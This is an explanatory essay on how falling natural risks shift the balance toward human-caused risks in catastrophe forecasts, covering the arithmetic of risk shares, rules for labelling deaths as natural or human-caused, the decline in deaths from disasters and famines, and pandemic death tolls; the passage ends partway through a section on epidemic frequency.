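# How falling natural risks shift the balance toward human-caused risks in long-run forecasts

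## What does it mean for the balance of risk to shift?

Forecasters who study global catastrophes try to estimate how likely it is that some event will kill a large part or all of humanity over the coming decades and centuries. They usually sort the causes into two groups. Natural risk is the chance of harm from an event that people did not set off, such as an asteroid impact, a volcanic eruption or a disease that jumps from animals to humans. Human-caused risk, which many authors call "anthropogenic", is the chance of harm from what people do or build, including war, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence.

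Many of these forecasters hold that the balance has shifted from natural to human-caused risks, so that most of the danger now comes from people. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, treat this as a hypothesis and look for an indirect test: if natural extinction risk turns out to be low enough, the relative weight of human-caused risk must be higher. A group's share of the risk can grow even while the total risk shrinks, and the size of that share also depends on which harms one counts and what one calls natural.

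### Rates and reference classes

Forecasters often express a risk as a hazard rate, the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A boiler with a constant hazard rate of 5% a year has a 0.95^10, or about 60%, chance of lasting ten years. If it does last, it is as likely to fail in the next year as a new one. Real boilers wear out, so their hazard rate rises with age. For species, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume a constant rate, because that assumption fits fossil records from a wide variety of groups well. The chance that a species survives beyond *t* years is then e^(−μt), where μ is the yearly extinction rate. Under this formula, a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year adds up to about 9.5% over a century.

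The simplest way to get such a number is to count past cases. A commuter whose train was late on 10 of the last 200 mornings has a base rate of 5%, which is a sensible starting point for guessing about tomorrow. The 200 mornings are the reference class, the set of past cases being counted. If 20 of those mornings were icy and the train was late on 6 of them, the base rate for an icy morning is 30%. Both counts are correct, and the commuter can't determine by arithmetic which class tomorrow belongs to. The problem is worse for a danger with no precedent, because no class of past cases contains it and the forecaster has to borrow one that seems similar enough.

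### Three scales of harm

Statements about risk often conflate very different amounts of harm. The smallest scale covers the deaths that floods, earthquakes, epidemics and wars cause in ordinary years. A global catastrophe is far larger, and here means an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, or over 800 million people at today's population. Other definitions differ. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also uses a threshold of about 10%, but it counts people affected rather than killed, so an event could qualify with far fewer deaths. It also reserves "catastrophic" for disasters from which humanity could recover.

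Extinction is much harder to bring about. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) points out that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, in every environment people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves. An event that killed 90% of humanity would still leave some 800 million people, roughly as many as were alive in the mid-eighteenth century. Some authors prefer the wider term "existential catastrophe", which means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential by extinction or something equally permanent. They prefer it because analysts worry at least as much about similarly bad outcomes that people would survive, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

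Evidence about disasters of one size may be of very little use for judging the risk of disasters of another size. Suppose that river floods kill 50,000 people every year, and that each year there is also a 1-in-100,000 chance of an eruption that would kill a billion. Over the very long run, such eruptions would kill an average of 10,000 people a year. Levees then reduce flood deaths to 10,000 a year. A century of statistics would show an 80% fall in deaths, and there is about a 99.9% chance that no such eruption would appear in them, but the levees would not have changed the chance of a global catastrophe.

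The example is extreme, but many kinds of disaster pose the same problem. Their sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme events are rare but far more common than a bell curve would allow, so a short record contains mostly small events and is a poor guide to large ones. Inferring the risk of smaller disasters from the absence of the largest can also fail. *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years, which is good evidence about extinction but weak evidence about global catastrophe, because a species that lost a tenth of its members every few thousand years could have survived just as long.

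### The arithmetic of shares

Let N be the natural risk per year and H the human-caused risk per year, both measured at the same scale of harm. The human-caused share of the total is

H / (N + H).

Say that N is 4 per 1,000 and H is 1 per 1,000. The share is 1/5, or 20%. If N then falls to 1 per 1,000 while H stays put, the share becomes 1/2, or 50%. Nobody is in more danger from other people than before, and the total risk has dropped from 5 to 2 per 1,000. (Adding the two risks slightly overcounts the years in which both events happen. With independent risks of 4 and 1 per 1,000 the exact total is 4.996, so the error is harmless at this size.)

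The same 50% can also result from people becoming more dangerous. The table compares these two cases with the starting point and adds a third in which both risks fall.

| Case | N (per 1,000 a year) | H (per 1,000 a year) | Human-caused share | Total (per 1,000 a year) | Chance of at least one event in a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 1 | 20% | 5 | 39% |
| Natural risk falls | 1 | 1 | 50% | 2 | 18% |
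| Human-caused risk rises | 4 | 4 | 50% | 8 | 55% |
| Both fall, natural risk faster | 1 | 0.5 | 33% | 1.5 | 14% |

A reader who knew only that the share had risen from 20% to 50% could not tell whether the chance of disaster over the coming century was 18% or 55%. In the last row, the share rises even though human-caused risk has halved. The share depends only on the ratio of H to N, so it rises whenever natural risk falls proportionally faster than human-caused risk. Calculating H from a share *s* also requires N, since H = N × s/(1 − s). A human-caused share of 90% means a yearly human-caused risk of 9 in 1,000 if natural risk is 1 in 1,000, and 9 in a million if natural risk is 1 in a million.

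A fall in natural risk is not by itself a reason to raise an estimate of human-caused risk. Someone who thinks human-caused risk has grown needs evidence about weapons, laboratories or machines. The fall in natural risk can still matter for priorities, because it changes how much of the remaining risk comes from each source. A government that wants to reduce total risk may reasonably move money from natural risks to human-caused ones.

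The anthropogenic share of risk also depends on how risks are grouped. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) lists natural causes, anthropogenic sources such as nuclear conflict, and "emerging threats" such as misaligned artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI that is far more capable than people and has aims that conflict with theirs. If the three groups had weights of 1, 2 and 3, numbers invented for illustration, the anthropogenic share would be 33% with emerging threats counted separately. The same weights would give 83% if emerging threats were counted as anthropogenic because people build AI.

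### How an estimate of risk can fall

Terms from disaster research help explain why N or H has fallen. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* separates the hazard (the process or activity that may do harm) from exposure (people, homes and other assets being in its way) and vulnerability (the conditions that make them susceptible to it). An upstream dam reduces the hazard by making floods rarer. Putting houses on stilts reduces the residents' vulnerability, and moving the village uphill reduces its exposure. Both lower the risk without changing the river. The estimated risk can also fall with no change in the river or the village, if surveyors find that the water never reaches the houses.

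Asteroid 2024 YR4 is an unusually clear example of a risk estimate that fell only because astronomers learned more about the object. A survey telescope in Chile first observed it on 27 December 2024, according to *2024 YR4*, the International Asteroid Warning Network's page on the asteroid. By late January, the estimated chance of a collision with Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed 1%, the level at which the network issues a notification. According to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), the estimate was 3.1% on 18 February, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. New observations cut it to 1.5% the next day, then to 0.28%, and soon afterwards to 0.004%.

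The asteroid was on the same course the whole time. Astronomers could at first say only that in December 2032 it would be somewhere within a long region of space, and Earth lay inside that region. As observations came in the region shrank. While Earth was still inside, it took up a growing fraction of what was left, so the estimated chance of impact went up. Once the region had shrunk away from Earth the estimate collapsed. So neither the rise nor the fall recorded any change in the physical danger. The chance of a collision with the Moon went the same way: NASA still put it at 1.7% in February 2025, and it dropped to zero in March 2026 after the James Webb Space Telescope had observed the asteroid again. (At about 60 metres across, 2024 YR4 was in any case a threat to a city or a region, nowhere near the scale of a global catastrophe.)

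These routes have different implications for what a trend means. If an estimate of natural risk falls because knowledge has improved, the earlier estimate was less accurate, and earlier generations were not necessarily in greater danger. If it falls because people have become less vulnerable, the improvement is real, but it lasts only as long as the granaries, hospitals and warning systems do. Lower vulnerability may also reduce H. Food stores that would carry a country through the cold years after a great eruption would also be some help after a nuclear war, whereas deflecting an asteroid would not reduce the risk from war. The example in which N falls and H stays at 1 is therefore a simplification, and whether it is fair depends on why N fell.

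### What counts as natural

The discussion so far depends on being able to distinguish natural risks from human-caused ones, but many disaster researchers reject the label "natural disaster" altogether. Any disaster involves a trigger, such as an earthquake; conditions that leave people vulnerable to it, such as poverty or poor construction; and a response, which may be quick, late or absent. People influence the conditions and the response even when they have no influence on the trigger.

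Chmutina and von Meding (2019), in *A Dilemma of Language*, trace the argument that disasters are not purely natural to a letter Rousseau wrote to Voltaire in 1756, a year after an earthquake and tsunami destroyed Lisbon. Rousseau suggested that the density of the city's population had added to the toll. Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner gave the argument its best-known modern form in 1976, in *Taking the Naturalness out of Natural Disasters*. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction has since adopted it as official language, and its campaign page *No Natural Disasters* summarizes it as "Disaster = hazard + exposure + vulnerability". Multiplication would be more accurate than addition, because even the strongest earthquake causes no disaster if no people are exposed to it.

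Researchers have been slow to change their vocabulary. Chmutina and von Meding examined 589 articles from six disaster journals that used the phrase "natural disaster" while also dealing with human vulnerability. In 522 of them, researchers seemed to use it out of habit, without considering what it implied. In 59 they used it to mark a natural trigger, and in 13 they criticised it, with some articles falling into more than one group. The sample included only articles containing the phrase, so the study doesn't measure how common it is in the field.

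Defenders of the phrase "natural disaster" make a serious case that it distinguishes an earthquake from a nuclear accident, and that blaming everything on society neglects the geophysics. Chmutina and von Meding reply that nobody denies that natural hazards exist. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since one is describing what started the event and the other why people died. For long-run forecasting, the disagreement is about which rule to use when counting deaths as natural or human-caused, and a hypothetical drought shows how much that choice matters.

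Suppose a province has two equally severe droughts, ten years apart. The first kills 10,000 people in remote villages, while public granaries feed everyone else. The ministry later sells the grain to pay its debts, and the second drought kills 100,000 people.

- **Label by trigger.** Nobody set off the drought, so all 100,000 deaths count as natural.
- **Label by main cause.** The earlier drought suggests that the empty granaries account for 90,000 of the deaths. That makes the sale of the grain the main cause, and all 100,000 deaths go down as human-caused.
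- **Label by what would have prevented the deaths.** Full granaries would have saved 90,000 people, whose deaths count as human-caused. The 10,000 whom the granaries would not have reached count as natural.

If a war in the same decade also killed 100,000 people, the human-caused share of the decade's deaths would be 50% when deaths are classified by trigger, 100% by main cause and 95% by prevention.

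The main-cause rule is probably the closest to ordinary speech, but it is the least stable of the three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* retells a famine example from the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in which an Indian peasant names the drought as the cause while a world food authority names the government's failure to build up reserves. Neither is wrong about the facts. The same encyclopedia's *The Metaphysics of Causation* reports Hart and Honoré's suggestion that people call a condition a cause when it departs from what is normal and treat the rest as background. By that standard, the empty granaries in the invented province stand out as the cause because they used to be full. If they had been empty every year, the drought would be the unusual condition, and the same deaths would count as natural.

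A different problem with labelling by prevention is that too many things would have prevented the harm. The 2024 revision of *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of flowers that die while their owner is on holiday. They would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen had watered them, yet most people blame only the gardener. Similarly, a foreign government with spare grain could have saved the province. The rule needs a further standard for who ought to have acted, or at least for what was feasible.

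Feasibility also changes over time. Before railways and steamships, nobody could have moved enough grain to an inland province in time, so the deaths in a drought there would have counted as natural. Once the transport exists, the same deaths count as human-caused. Under this rule, the balance shifts toward human-caused risk as technology improves, even if people do nothing more harmful than before.

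Defining natural risk as harm from events that people did not set off means choosing the trigger rule. Of the three rules, this is the most practical for comparing centuries, because a drought still counts as natural after railways arrive. Some cases are still hard to classify under this rule. UNDRR's official 2017 definition, *Hazard*, has a separate "socionatural" category for hazards with mixed origins and mentions climate change in that connection. The definition also leaves out armed conflict, so its "anthropogenic" hazards exclude one of the main things that catastrophe forecasters mean by the word. UNDRR's 2025 list sorts 281 hazards into eight types, from "extraterrestrial" to "societal", instead of relying on a two-way split.

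People can also increase a risk that has a natural trigger. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of a disease that emerges naturally and that modern technology then spreads further. Air travel may have made such a disease more dangerous than similar diseases were for earlier humans. Their method of inferring today's natural risk from past survival covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen, so it would not capture this added danger.

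## Have natural disasters and famines become less deadly?

Floods, storms, droughts and earthquakes kill a far smaller share of humanity than they did a century ago. Our World in Data's *Natural Disasters*, which charts deaths by decade since 1900, reports that the death rate fell by more than 90%. World population grew fourfold over the same century, so a 90% fall in the rate means 60% fewer deaths. Before 1950, single events that killed more than a million people were not rare. In most of the past 15 years, disasters killed between 10,000 and 20,000 people, about 0.02% of all deaths. These figures leave out deaths from heat and cold, which some countries count carefully and others hardly at all.

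A cyclone killed more than 300,000 people in Bangladesh in 1970, and another killed 140,000 there in 1991. In 2020, Cyclone Amphan, one of the strongest storms on record in the Bay of Bengal, killed 26 people in the country, according to Our World in Data's *The world has become more resilient to disasters* (2024). Early warnings and evacuations saved tens of thousands of lives, possibly hundreds of thousands.

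The same article applies the distinction between hazard, exposure and vulnerability to the whole world. Hazards have not weakened, and climate change has probably made some of them worse. Exposure has grown because there are more people and many of them have moved to coastal cities, so the fall must come from lower vulnerability. Chile and Japan enforce strict building standards against earthquakes, harvests are larger, and richer households can afford sturdier homes and recover faster. But about a third of the world, mostly in the poorest countries, still has no early warning system.

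### Missing disasters and double-counted droughts

The charts rely on EM-DAT, a database that the Centre for Research on the Epidemiology of Disasters in Belgium maintains. The centre began compiling records only in 1973 and reconstructed the earlier decades retrospectively. EM-DAT's *Specific Biases* strongly recommends excluding all pre-2000 data from trend analysis. That would leave about 25 years of data, with no visible trend in deaths. A few events dominate the deaths in those years: the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, Cyclone Nargis in 2008, and the earthquakes in Haiti in 2010 and in Turkey and Syria in 2023.

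The best-known flaw in the data is unlikely to explain the century-long decline in deaths. Our World in Data's *Is the number of natural disasters increasing?* explains that the early records contain mainly large events, because nobody registered the smaller ones at the time. This misled several UN bodies into reporting that disasters had become four or five times as frequent since the 1970s. But the missing events also make the early death tolls too low, so deaths probably fell by more than the records show. The decline also has some support from outside EM-DAT. Giuseppe Formetta and Luc Feyen used a database kept by the reinsurer Munich Re and found that vulnerability fell substantially between the 1980s and the 2010s.

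When a drought or flood leads to famine, disaster and famine datasets both count the people who starve or die of the diseases that accompany hunger. The years in which disasters killed millions were usually years of major drought or flood, and Our World in Data's *A century of global deaths from disasters* (2022) notes that these often led to famines. The deadliest drought in Statista's *Deaths due to drought worldwide* struck the Chinese provinces of Henan, Shaanxi and Gansu in 1928 and killed an estimated three million people. The World Peace Foundation, a research institute at Tufts University, lists the same catastrophe as a famine, with an estimated ten million deaths in those provinces and some neighbouring ones between 1928 and 1930.

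A forecaster who cites the fall in disaster deaths and the fall in famine deaths as separate evidence therefore counts much of the same improvement twice. The overlap also makes the disaster series inconsistent over time. The early decades include huge drought tolls, but EM-DAT, by its own account, misses drought deaths because they are indirect. The Somali famine of 2011 and 2012, which came with both drought and war, killed about 258,000 people by the Foundation's estimate. Counting all of them as drought deaths would add about 130,000 a year to world totals that are normally below 20,000.

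Part of the recorded fall in "natural disaster" deaths may reflect a change in how deaths are classified. The evidence for storms is much clearer, because drownings in a storm are counted as storm deaths in any decade. Earthquakes can still kill more than 100,000 people in a bad year. The disappearance of years with millions of deaths largely reflects a fall in famine deaths, so the evidence for it has to come from famine records.

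### A century and a half of great famines

The World Peace Foundation's catalogue covers famines since 1870 that killed at least 100,000 people. According to its *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (2025), the catalogue aims to count excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without the famine. The count includes deaths from disease and exposure as well as hunger, but excludes deaths from direct violence. The catalogue covers ordinary food crises, deliberate starvation in war or genocide, and long emergencies in which a society collapses.

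For each famine, the compilers use the most credible estimate in the literature, or the median where several are equally credible. The earlier 2016 version generally used the lowest credible figure. Where a famine clearly passed the threshold but has no good estimate, they enter "100,000+". They warn that the estimation methods vary so much that the result is closer to a catalogue than a dataset, and that it can support only general conclusions.

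Great famines killed about 130 million people between 1870 and 1970 and fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022, according to the World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*. The Foundation describes the later total as 6% of the earlier one, but the later period is only about half as long. Average annual deaths fell by 87%, from about 1.3 million to about 170,000.

Famines became only slightly less frequent, with about five new ones per decade until the middle of the twentieth century and about four per decade since 1950. Yearly deaths fell by 87% while frequency fell by a fifth, which implies that the average famine became about 84% less deadly. This figure is rough because the two comparisons split the record at different dates. In the World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2025), the median death toll fell from about a million for famines that began before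 1970 to about 250,000 for those that began later. Some thirty of the earlier famines killed a million or more people, but only two of the later ones did, in Bangladesh in 1974 and in Cambodia between 1975 and 1979.

The number of famines is the less reliable part of this calculation because it depends on how the compilers separate one famine from another. They count the starvation in eastern Europe and the Soviet Union during the Second World War as seven famines, but the Chinese famine of 1928 to 1930 as one. The Foundation also considers the number of famines less reliable than the number of deaths.

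### Why famines kill fewer people

Most people who die in a famine die of infectious disease, as Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) explains. Hunger weakens them, and migration and dirty water spread cholera, measles and other infections. Vaccination, clean water and basic medicine can therefore reduce the death toll even when people are just as hungry. During the siege of Leningrad, for example, the city had a fairly healthy population and kept some of its sanitation working, so most of its roughly 800,000 victims died of starvation and few died of contagious disease.

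Better transport can keep a local harvest failure from causing a food shortage, but only if somebody is able and willing to use it to bring in grain. Northern China had similar droughts in the 1870s and in 1920. The first killed between 9 and 13 million people and the second about half a million. One important reason for the difference is that new transport links allowed prompt relief. But the famine of 1928 to 1930 killed ten million people in much the same region, even though the railways were still there. By then China was deep in conflict between warlords, and the Foundation's entry lists displacement and the collapse of government capacity alongside drought and locusts.

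The economist Amartya Sen gave the most influential account of why food can fail to reach people. He argued that people often starve in famines because they cannot obtain food, even when enough exists. A household depends on its "exchange entitlement", the food it can get in return for its labour or possessions. If a farm worker's daily wage buys two kilograms of rice and the price triples, the same wage buys only two-thirds of a kilogram, even if warehouses are full. Selling a cow may not help, because many neighbours sell cows at once in a famine and the price of cows collapses.

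Sen's best-known case is the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed about three million people. In Sen's account, the harvest was only moderately short, but traders held back rice and frightened buyers stocked up, so the amount on the market fell far more than the amount grown. In the Bangladesh famine of 1974, food available per person did not drop at all, so measuring the country's food supply would not have revealed the famine. The economist Martin Ravallion argued that severe floods led people to expect a shortage, and that the resulting panic buying and speculation created one. Others blame doubts about whether the government could keep buying food cheaply enough to hold prices down.

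If famine is a failure of access to food, higher incomes should prevent it even when the weather does not improve. The record fits this. In *Natural Disasters and Man-made Famines*, Alex de Waal, who leads the Foundation's famine research, plotted famines against national income. Every famine with a natural trigger struck a country with a yearly income per head below $1,100 in 2011 prices. Most countries had passed that level by the 1980s, the last decade in which he finds drought-triggered famines. The exact figure deserves little weight, since he drew the line after seeing the data and only 16 famines in the plot had natural triggers. Countries can also fall back below it, as Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen have, largely because of war and misrule.

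Politics accounts for much of the rest. Sen observed in 1999 that no functioning multiparty democracy had ever had a famine, because voters and a free press punish governments that let people starve. Herre, Samborska and colleagues (2017), in *Famines*, checked this against the Foundation's list and found one large exception between 1870 and 2023, in north-east Nigeria from 2016 to 2019, during the government's war with the rebel group Boko Haram. Democracies have let smaller groups starve. Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer argue that a government can even win votes this way if it spends the money on a larger group instead. Democracies also tend to be richer, so the pattern doesn't show how much of the difference is due to elections.

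The regimes that caused the worst famines have also gone. The World Peace Foundation's *Who is the World's Greatest Famine Criminal?* attributes 53 million deaths, almost 40% of the total since 1870, to famines deliberately created by five rulers: Mao Zedong, Adolf Hitler, Josef Stalin, King Leopold II of Belgium and Pol Pot. This part of the decline is the hardest to project forward because, while vaccines and railways accumulate over time, no comparable process prevents another such ruler from taking power.

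### How the catalogue assigns a cause

The Foundation records three layers of causes for each famine: the immediate trigger, the factors that stopped anyone from preventing it, and the lasting conditions that made people vulnerable. It then reduces these to one "main trigger", which can be climatic adversity, government policy, armed conflict or genocide. In de Waal's plot, which leaves out 11 early famines without income data, climate and other natural factors account for 16 famines, armed conflict for 36, policy for 11 and genocide for 5.

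The Great Leap Forward famine in China, the deadliest on record, is coded as a policy famine. The World Peace Foundation's *Mao's Great Leap Forward Famine in Perspective* describes how it happened. In 1958 Mao launched a drive to industrialise the country. Officials moved peasants into communes, banned private cooking and shifted farm workers into backyard steel production. Harvests fell short, but local officials competed to report record ones because they feared punishment and hoped for promotion. The state based its share of the grain on these false reports, and in many places that share was all the grain there was. Famine had set in by the spring of 1959, but the leadership began to reverse course only in 1961. Sichuan province alone eventually lost more than ten million people.

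Even some of the crop losses that look natural resulted from policy. Mao's government had ordered the mass killing of sparrows, which ate insects as well as grain. Research by Shaoda Wang, discussed in VoxDev's *The Four Pests campaign and China's Great Famine* (2026), finds that losing the birds reduced crop yields and helped turn a food crisis into a catastrophe. The famine resulted from deliberate policy, but Mao did not design it to kill people on that scale, so the Foundation doesn't list it under genocide.

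Other cases are more contested. The compilers lean towards calling the Ukrainian famine of 1932 and 1933 a genocide, while some scholars attribute it to disastrous policy without genocidal intent. For Tigray in Ethiopia, the compilers use "armed conflict" until there is more research. Neither dispute affects the division between natural and human causes, because all the proposed causes are human. The climate category does affect it, but the Foundation says that every famine in that category also had important political, military or economic causes.

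### Does the decline survive scrutiny?

The decline is still large without China's Great Leap Forward famine, which accounts for 36 million of the 130 million deaths before 1970. Excluding it lowers the earlier average to about 940,000 deaths a year and reduces the decline from 87% to 82%. Estimates of the famine's toll range from about 25 million, which the Foundation used in 2016, to the historian Frank Dikötter's 45 million.

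Modern estimates may also be too low. According to the older Our World in Data page, figures for the famines in North Korea in the 1990s and in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 1998 differ by several million deaths. The Foundation's figures, 330,000 and 290,000, are at the low end. If the true toll since 1970 is twice what the catalogue shows, and we also exclude the Great Leap Forward, yearly deaths still fall by about 63%. Deaths per person fall much more steeply because world population roughly tripled between the midpoints of the two periods.

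The early figures could be too high or too low. Careful demographic work usually produces lower estimates than contemporary observers did, so some of the old tolls are probably inflated. But there must also be famines that nobody recorded. For the worst early episode, from 1876 to 1878, State of the Planet's *What Caused the Great Famine?* (2017) gives 30 to 60 million deaths worldwide, whereas the Foundation's entries for India, China and Brazil add up to 16 million. The starting date also leaves out the 1860s, when starvation during the Taiping Rebellion in China may have killed tens of millions. Using the higher estimate or starting earlier would make the decline larger.

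The threshold of 100,000 deaths excludes smaller famines, even very severe ones. A 1980 famine in Karamoja, Uganda, killed up to 21% of the population but fell below the threshold. As famines get smaller, the catalogue omits more of them, which would exaggerate the decline in deaths. However, the older Our World in Data page used a threshold of only 1,000 deaths and showed the same sharp fall.

A fixed threshold has the opposite effect on the count of famines. In 1870, 100,000 deaths was about one person in 13,000 worldwide. The same fraction today would be over 600,000 people, and no famine in the catalogue that began after 1990 has reached that number. (The closest, in the Central African Republic, is estimated at 553,000 deaths, a figure the Foundation marks as provisional or a minimum.) The frequency of great famines is therefore nearly constant only if population growth is ignored, and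 as a share of humanity, large famines have become much rarer as well as less deadly.

The decline in deaths passes these tests, but it is weak evidence about global catastrophes, because even the largest of these famines were much smaller. The Great Leap Forward famine killed a little over 1% of the world's population, and the higher estimates for the famines of the 1870s are about 3%.

### The return of famine in the 2020s

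Great famines almost disappeared in the first decade of this century, and de Waal hoped that they were over. Deaths have since risen again. The Foundation calculates that famines killed about as many people in the last five years of its series as from 1990 to 2000. The famines it lists as beginning between 2011 and 2023 killed roughly 2.3 million people in Somalia, Syria, South Sudan, Nigeria, Yemen, the Central African Republic, Ethiopia and Sudan. That is about 160,000 deaths a year, close to the average since 1970 and far below the average before 1970.

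All of these famines are linked to war. The World Peace Foundation's *War Famines* names North Korea in the 1990s as the last country to suffer a great famine without being at war, and estimates that about one in ten ongoing wars produces one. The rise in famines came as the share of the world's population that is hungry fell from 8.7% in 2022 to 8.2% in 2024, according to the foundation's *Though Global Food Security Improves, Famines Are More Numerous*.

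News reports about famine usually rely on the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) rather than the Foundation's standard. The IPC is a UN-backed system that assesses how severe conditions are in a particular area. To classify an area as in famine, its analysts generally need evidence that at least a fifth of households face an extreme lack of food, that more than 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and that at least two people in every 10,000 are dying each day, which is 20 deaths a day in a district of 100,000. Such a district could meet the IPC standard for months and stay far below the Foundation's threshold. A long war can also kill hundreds of thousands of people across a large country without any one area meeting the IPC standard.

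By this standard 2025 was an exceptionally bad year. On 22 August the IPC's Famine Review Committee determined that there was famine in Gaza Governorate, after Israel restricted aid to the territory. The IPC withdrew the famine status in mid-December, according to de Zwarte, de Waal and Lumey in *Rethinking current famine classification*. The other confirmed famine was in Sudan, where civil war began in 2023. A World Food Programme official told Khorsandi, in *WFP Global Outlook*, that this was the first time this century that two famines had been confirmed in one year. The Foundation's catalogue lists Sudan's famine, with at least 100,000 deaths. When the Foundation published its annex in February 2025, Gaza was below the threshold and appeared only in a supplementary list.

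People may still not have enough to eat after a famine classification ends. Parts of South Sudan were officially in famine in February 2017 but no longer were by May, after aid arrived. Over the same months, the share of the country's population in a food crisis or worse rose from 32% to 45%. De Zwarte and colleagues think the thresholds for famine can also miss mass starvation. Death rates rise late, so many preventable deaths have already happened by the time they reach the required level.

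Far more people are at risk of famine than are living in one. The 2026 Global Report on Food Crises counted 266 million people in 47 countries and territories with high levels of acute food insecurity in 2025, according to GMA News' *War, drought, aid shortfall to fuel hunger in 2026, global report says* (2026). Of these, 1.4 million faced catastrophic conditions, in places including Haiti, Mali and Gaza. Even this smaller number can include people outside declared famines, because a household can be in catastrophe while the area around it does not meet the IPC's criteria for famine.

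Another danger in 2026 is El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific that set off the droughts of 1876. In June, meteorologists forecast a new one by the end of the year, and many expected it to be the strongest on record. The World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* post argues that China, India and Brazil, the countries worst hit in the 1870s, are no longer vulnerable, but that the Sahel, the Horn of Africa and Yemen are. Warning and relief have also become less dependable. The United States suspended its Famine Early Warning System in January 2025 and has closed its aid agency, USAID, and other donors have cut back. A drought as severe as the one in 1876 would probably kill far fewer people today than it did then, but more than if those systems were intact.

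### Moving deaths between the columns

How much of this history counts as natural depends on the labelling rule. The Foundation's table of famines lists several causes for each entry. One rule is to count a famine as natural if the first cause listed is a natural event, such as a drought, a flood or a cattle plague. This is a crude substitute for labelling famines by their trigger, but it gives a reasonable picture.

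| Famines that began in | Total deaths | Natural event listed first | Human cause listed first | Human share | Human-caused deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 32.5 million | 28.1 million | 4.4 million | 14% | 100,000 |
| 1914–1989 | 103.9 million | 19.7 million | 84.2 million | 81% | 1,110,000 |
| 1990–2024 | 3.7 million | 0.6 million | 3.1 million | 84% | 90,000 |

On this count, the human-caused share of famine deaths rose from 14% before 1914 to 84% after 1990. Yet human-caused famine killed slightly fewer people per year in the later period, even though the world's population was several times larger. Between those periods, it killed over a million people a year, about twelve times as many as after 1990, although the human-caused share was nearly the same.

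Labelling by main cause changes the first row most. The droughts of the 1870s and 1890s struck India while Britain was exploiting it and China while it was still recovering from the Opium Wars and the Taiping Rebellion. The Foundation believes that without those conditions the loss of life would "undoubtedly have been far less". If colonial rule and weak government were the main causes, nearly all of the 28 million deaths move to the human column. The ten million deaths from 1928 to 1930, one of the largest drought tolls in the record of natural disasters, also move there if warlord conflict was the main cause of that famine.

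If the Victorian famines count as man-made, the human share of famine deaths is close to 100% in every period. Human-caused famine deaths fell from about 740,000 a year before 1914 to about 100,000 a year since 1990, but the record no longer shows a shift from natural to human causes. A forecaster who calls the Victorian famines man-made therefore cannot also use them as evidence that nature used to be the main killer.

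## Have pandemics become less deadly?

The vaccines, clean water and basic medicine that made famines less deadly also saved lives in ordinary years. In the United States, infectious diseases killed about 800 of every 100,000 people in 1900 and fewer than 40 in 1980. AIDS later raised the rate, but it stayed far below its 1900 level. Smallpox killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century and has killed nobody since 1978.

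The record of pandemics is much harder to interpret. Tuberculosis and measles kill people every year, so a few decades of statistics are enough to show a decline, but great pandemics are too rare for that. *Global health 2050*, a Lancet commission's 2024 report, counts at least six worldwide outbreaks in the century before COVID-19, four or more of influenza and two of coronaviruses. All of them killed far fewer people than COVID-19, so anyone who judged the danger by those outbreaks alone would have underestimated it.

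### The largest death tolls

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. The first three rows below use its ranges. For COVID-19, countries reported about 7 million deaths, but estimates of excess deaths are two to four times that number. Likelier's *What are the odds of dying in the next pandemic?*, a web page that compiles such estimates, uses about 18 million.

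| Pandemic | Deaths | World population at the time | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1331–1353 | 75–200 million | 392 million | 19–51% |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 17–100 million | about 1.9 billion | 0.9–5% |
| HIV/AIDS, to 2020 | 25–35 million | about 6 billion | 0.4–0.6% |
| COVID-19 (excess deaths) | 14–28 million | 7.8 billion | 0.2–0.4% |

The Black Death is the only pandemic known to have killed more than a tenth of humanity. It probably counts as a global catastrophe even though it lasted over twenty years, because most of the deaths in Europe and the Middle East came within about five years. The Plague of Justinian, which began in 541, may also have killed more than a tenth. Cirillo and Taleb give a range of 25 to 100 million deaths in a world population of 213 million, although some historians think the true number was far lower.

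The shares fall from one row to the next, but four events picked for their size cannot establish a trend. *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers 524 years and finds that epidemics killed an average of 0.236% of humanity a year. Since 1900 the average has been about 0.03%, an eightfold drop. But 14 of the 524 years account for half of the longer average, and in each of two of those years epidemics supposedly killed about 10% of humanity. This is hard to reconcile with Cirillo and Taleb's list, where no epidemic after 1500 killed much more than 3% by their central estimates. Without those two years, the drop is still about sevenfold.

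### How often to expect another 1918

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to turn this history into a yearly probability. They collected data on 476 epidemics since 1600 and merged outbreaks of the same disease that overlapped in time, so that each entry represents a new or returning pathogen. They measured each epidemic's intensity by dividing its deaths by its duration in years and by the world's population when it began. The 1918 influenza killed about 32 million people over three years in a world of nearly 1.9 billion, so its intensity was 5.7 deaths per 1,000 people per year.

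Next, they fitted a curve to the intensities of the epidemics from 1600 to 1945. The curve has a heavy tail that approaches a power law with an exponent of 0.71. For any high level of intensity, epidemics at least twice that intense are about 61% as common (2^−0.71) as those that reach it, and epidemics at least ten times that intense are about a fifth as common. If intensities followed a bell curve, epidemics ten times that intense would be practically impossible.

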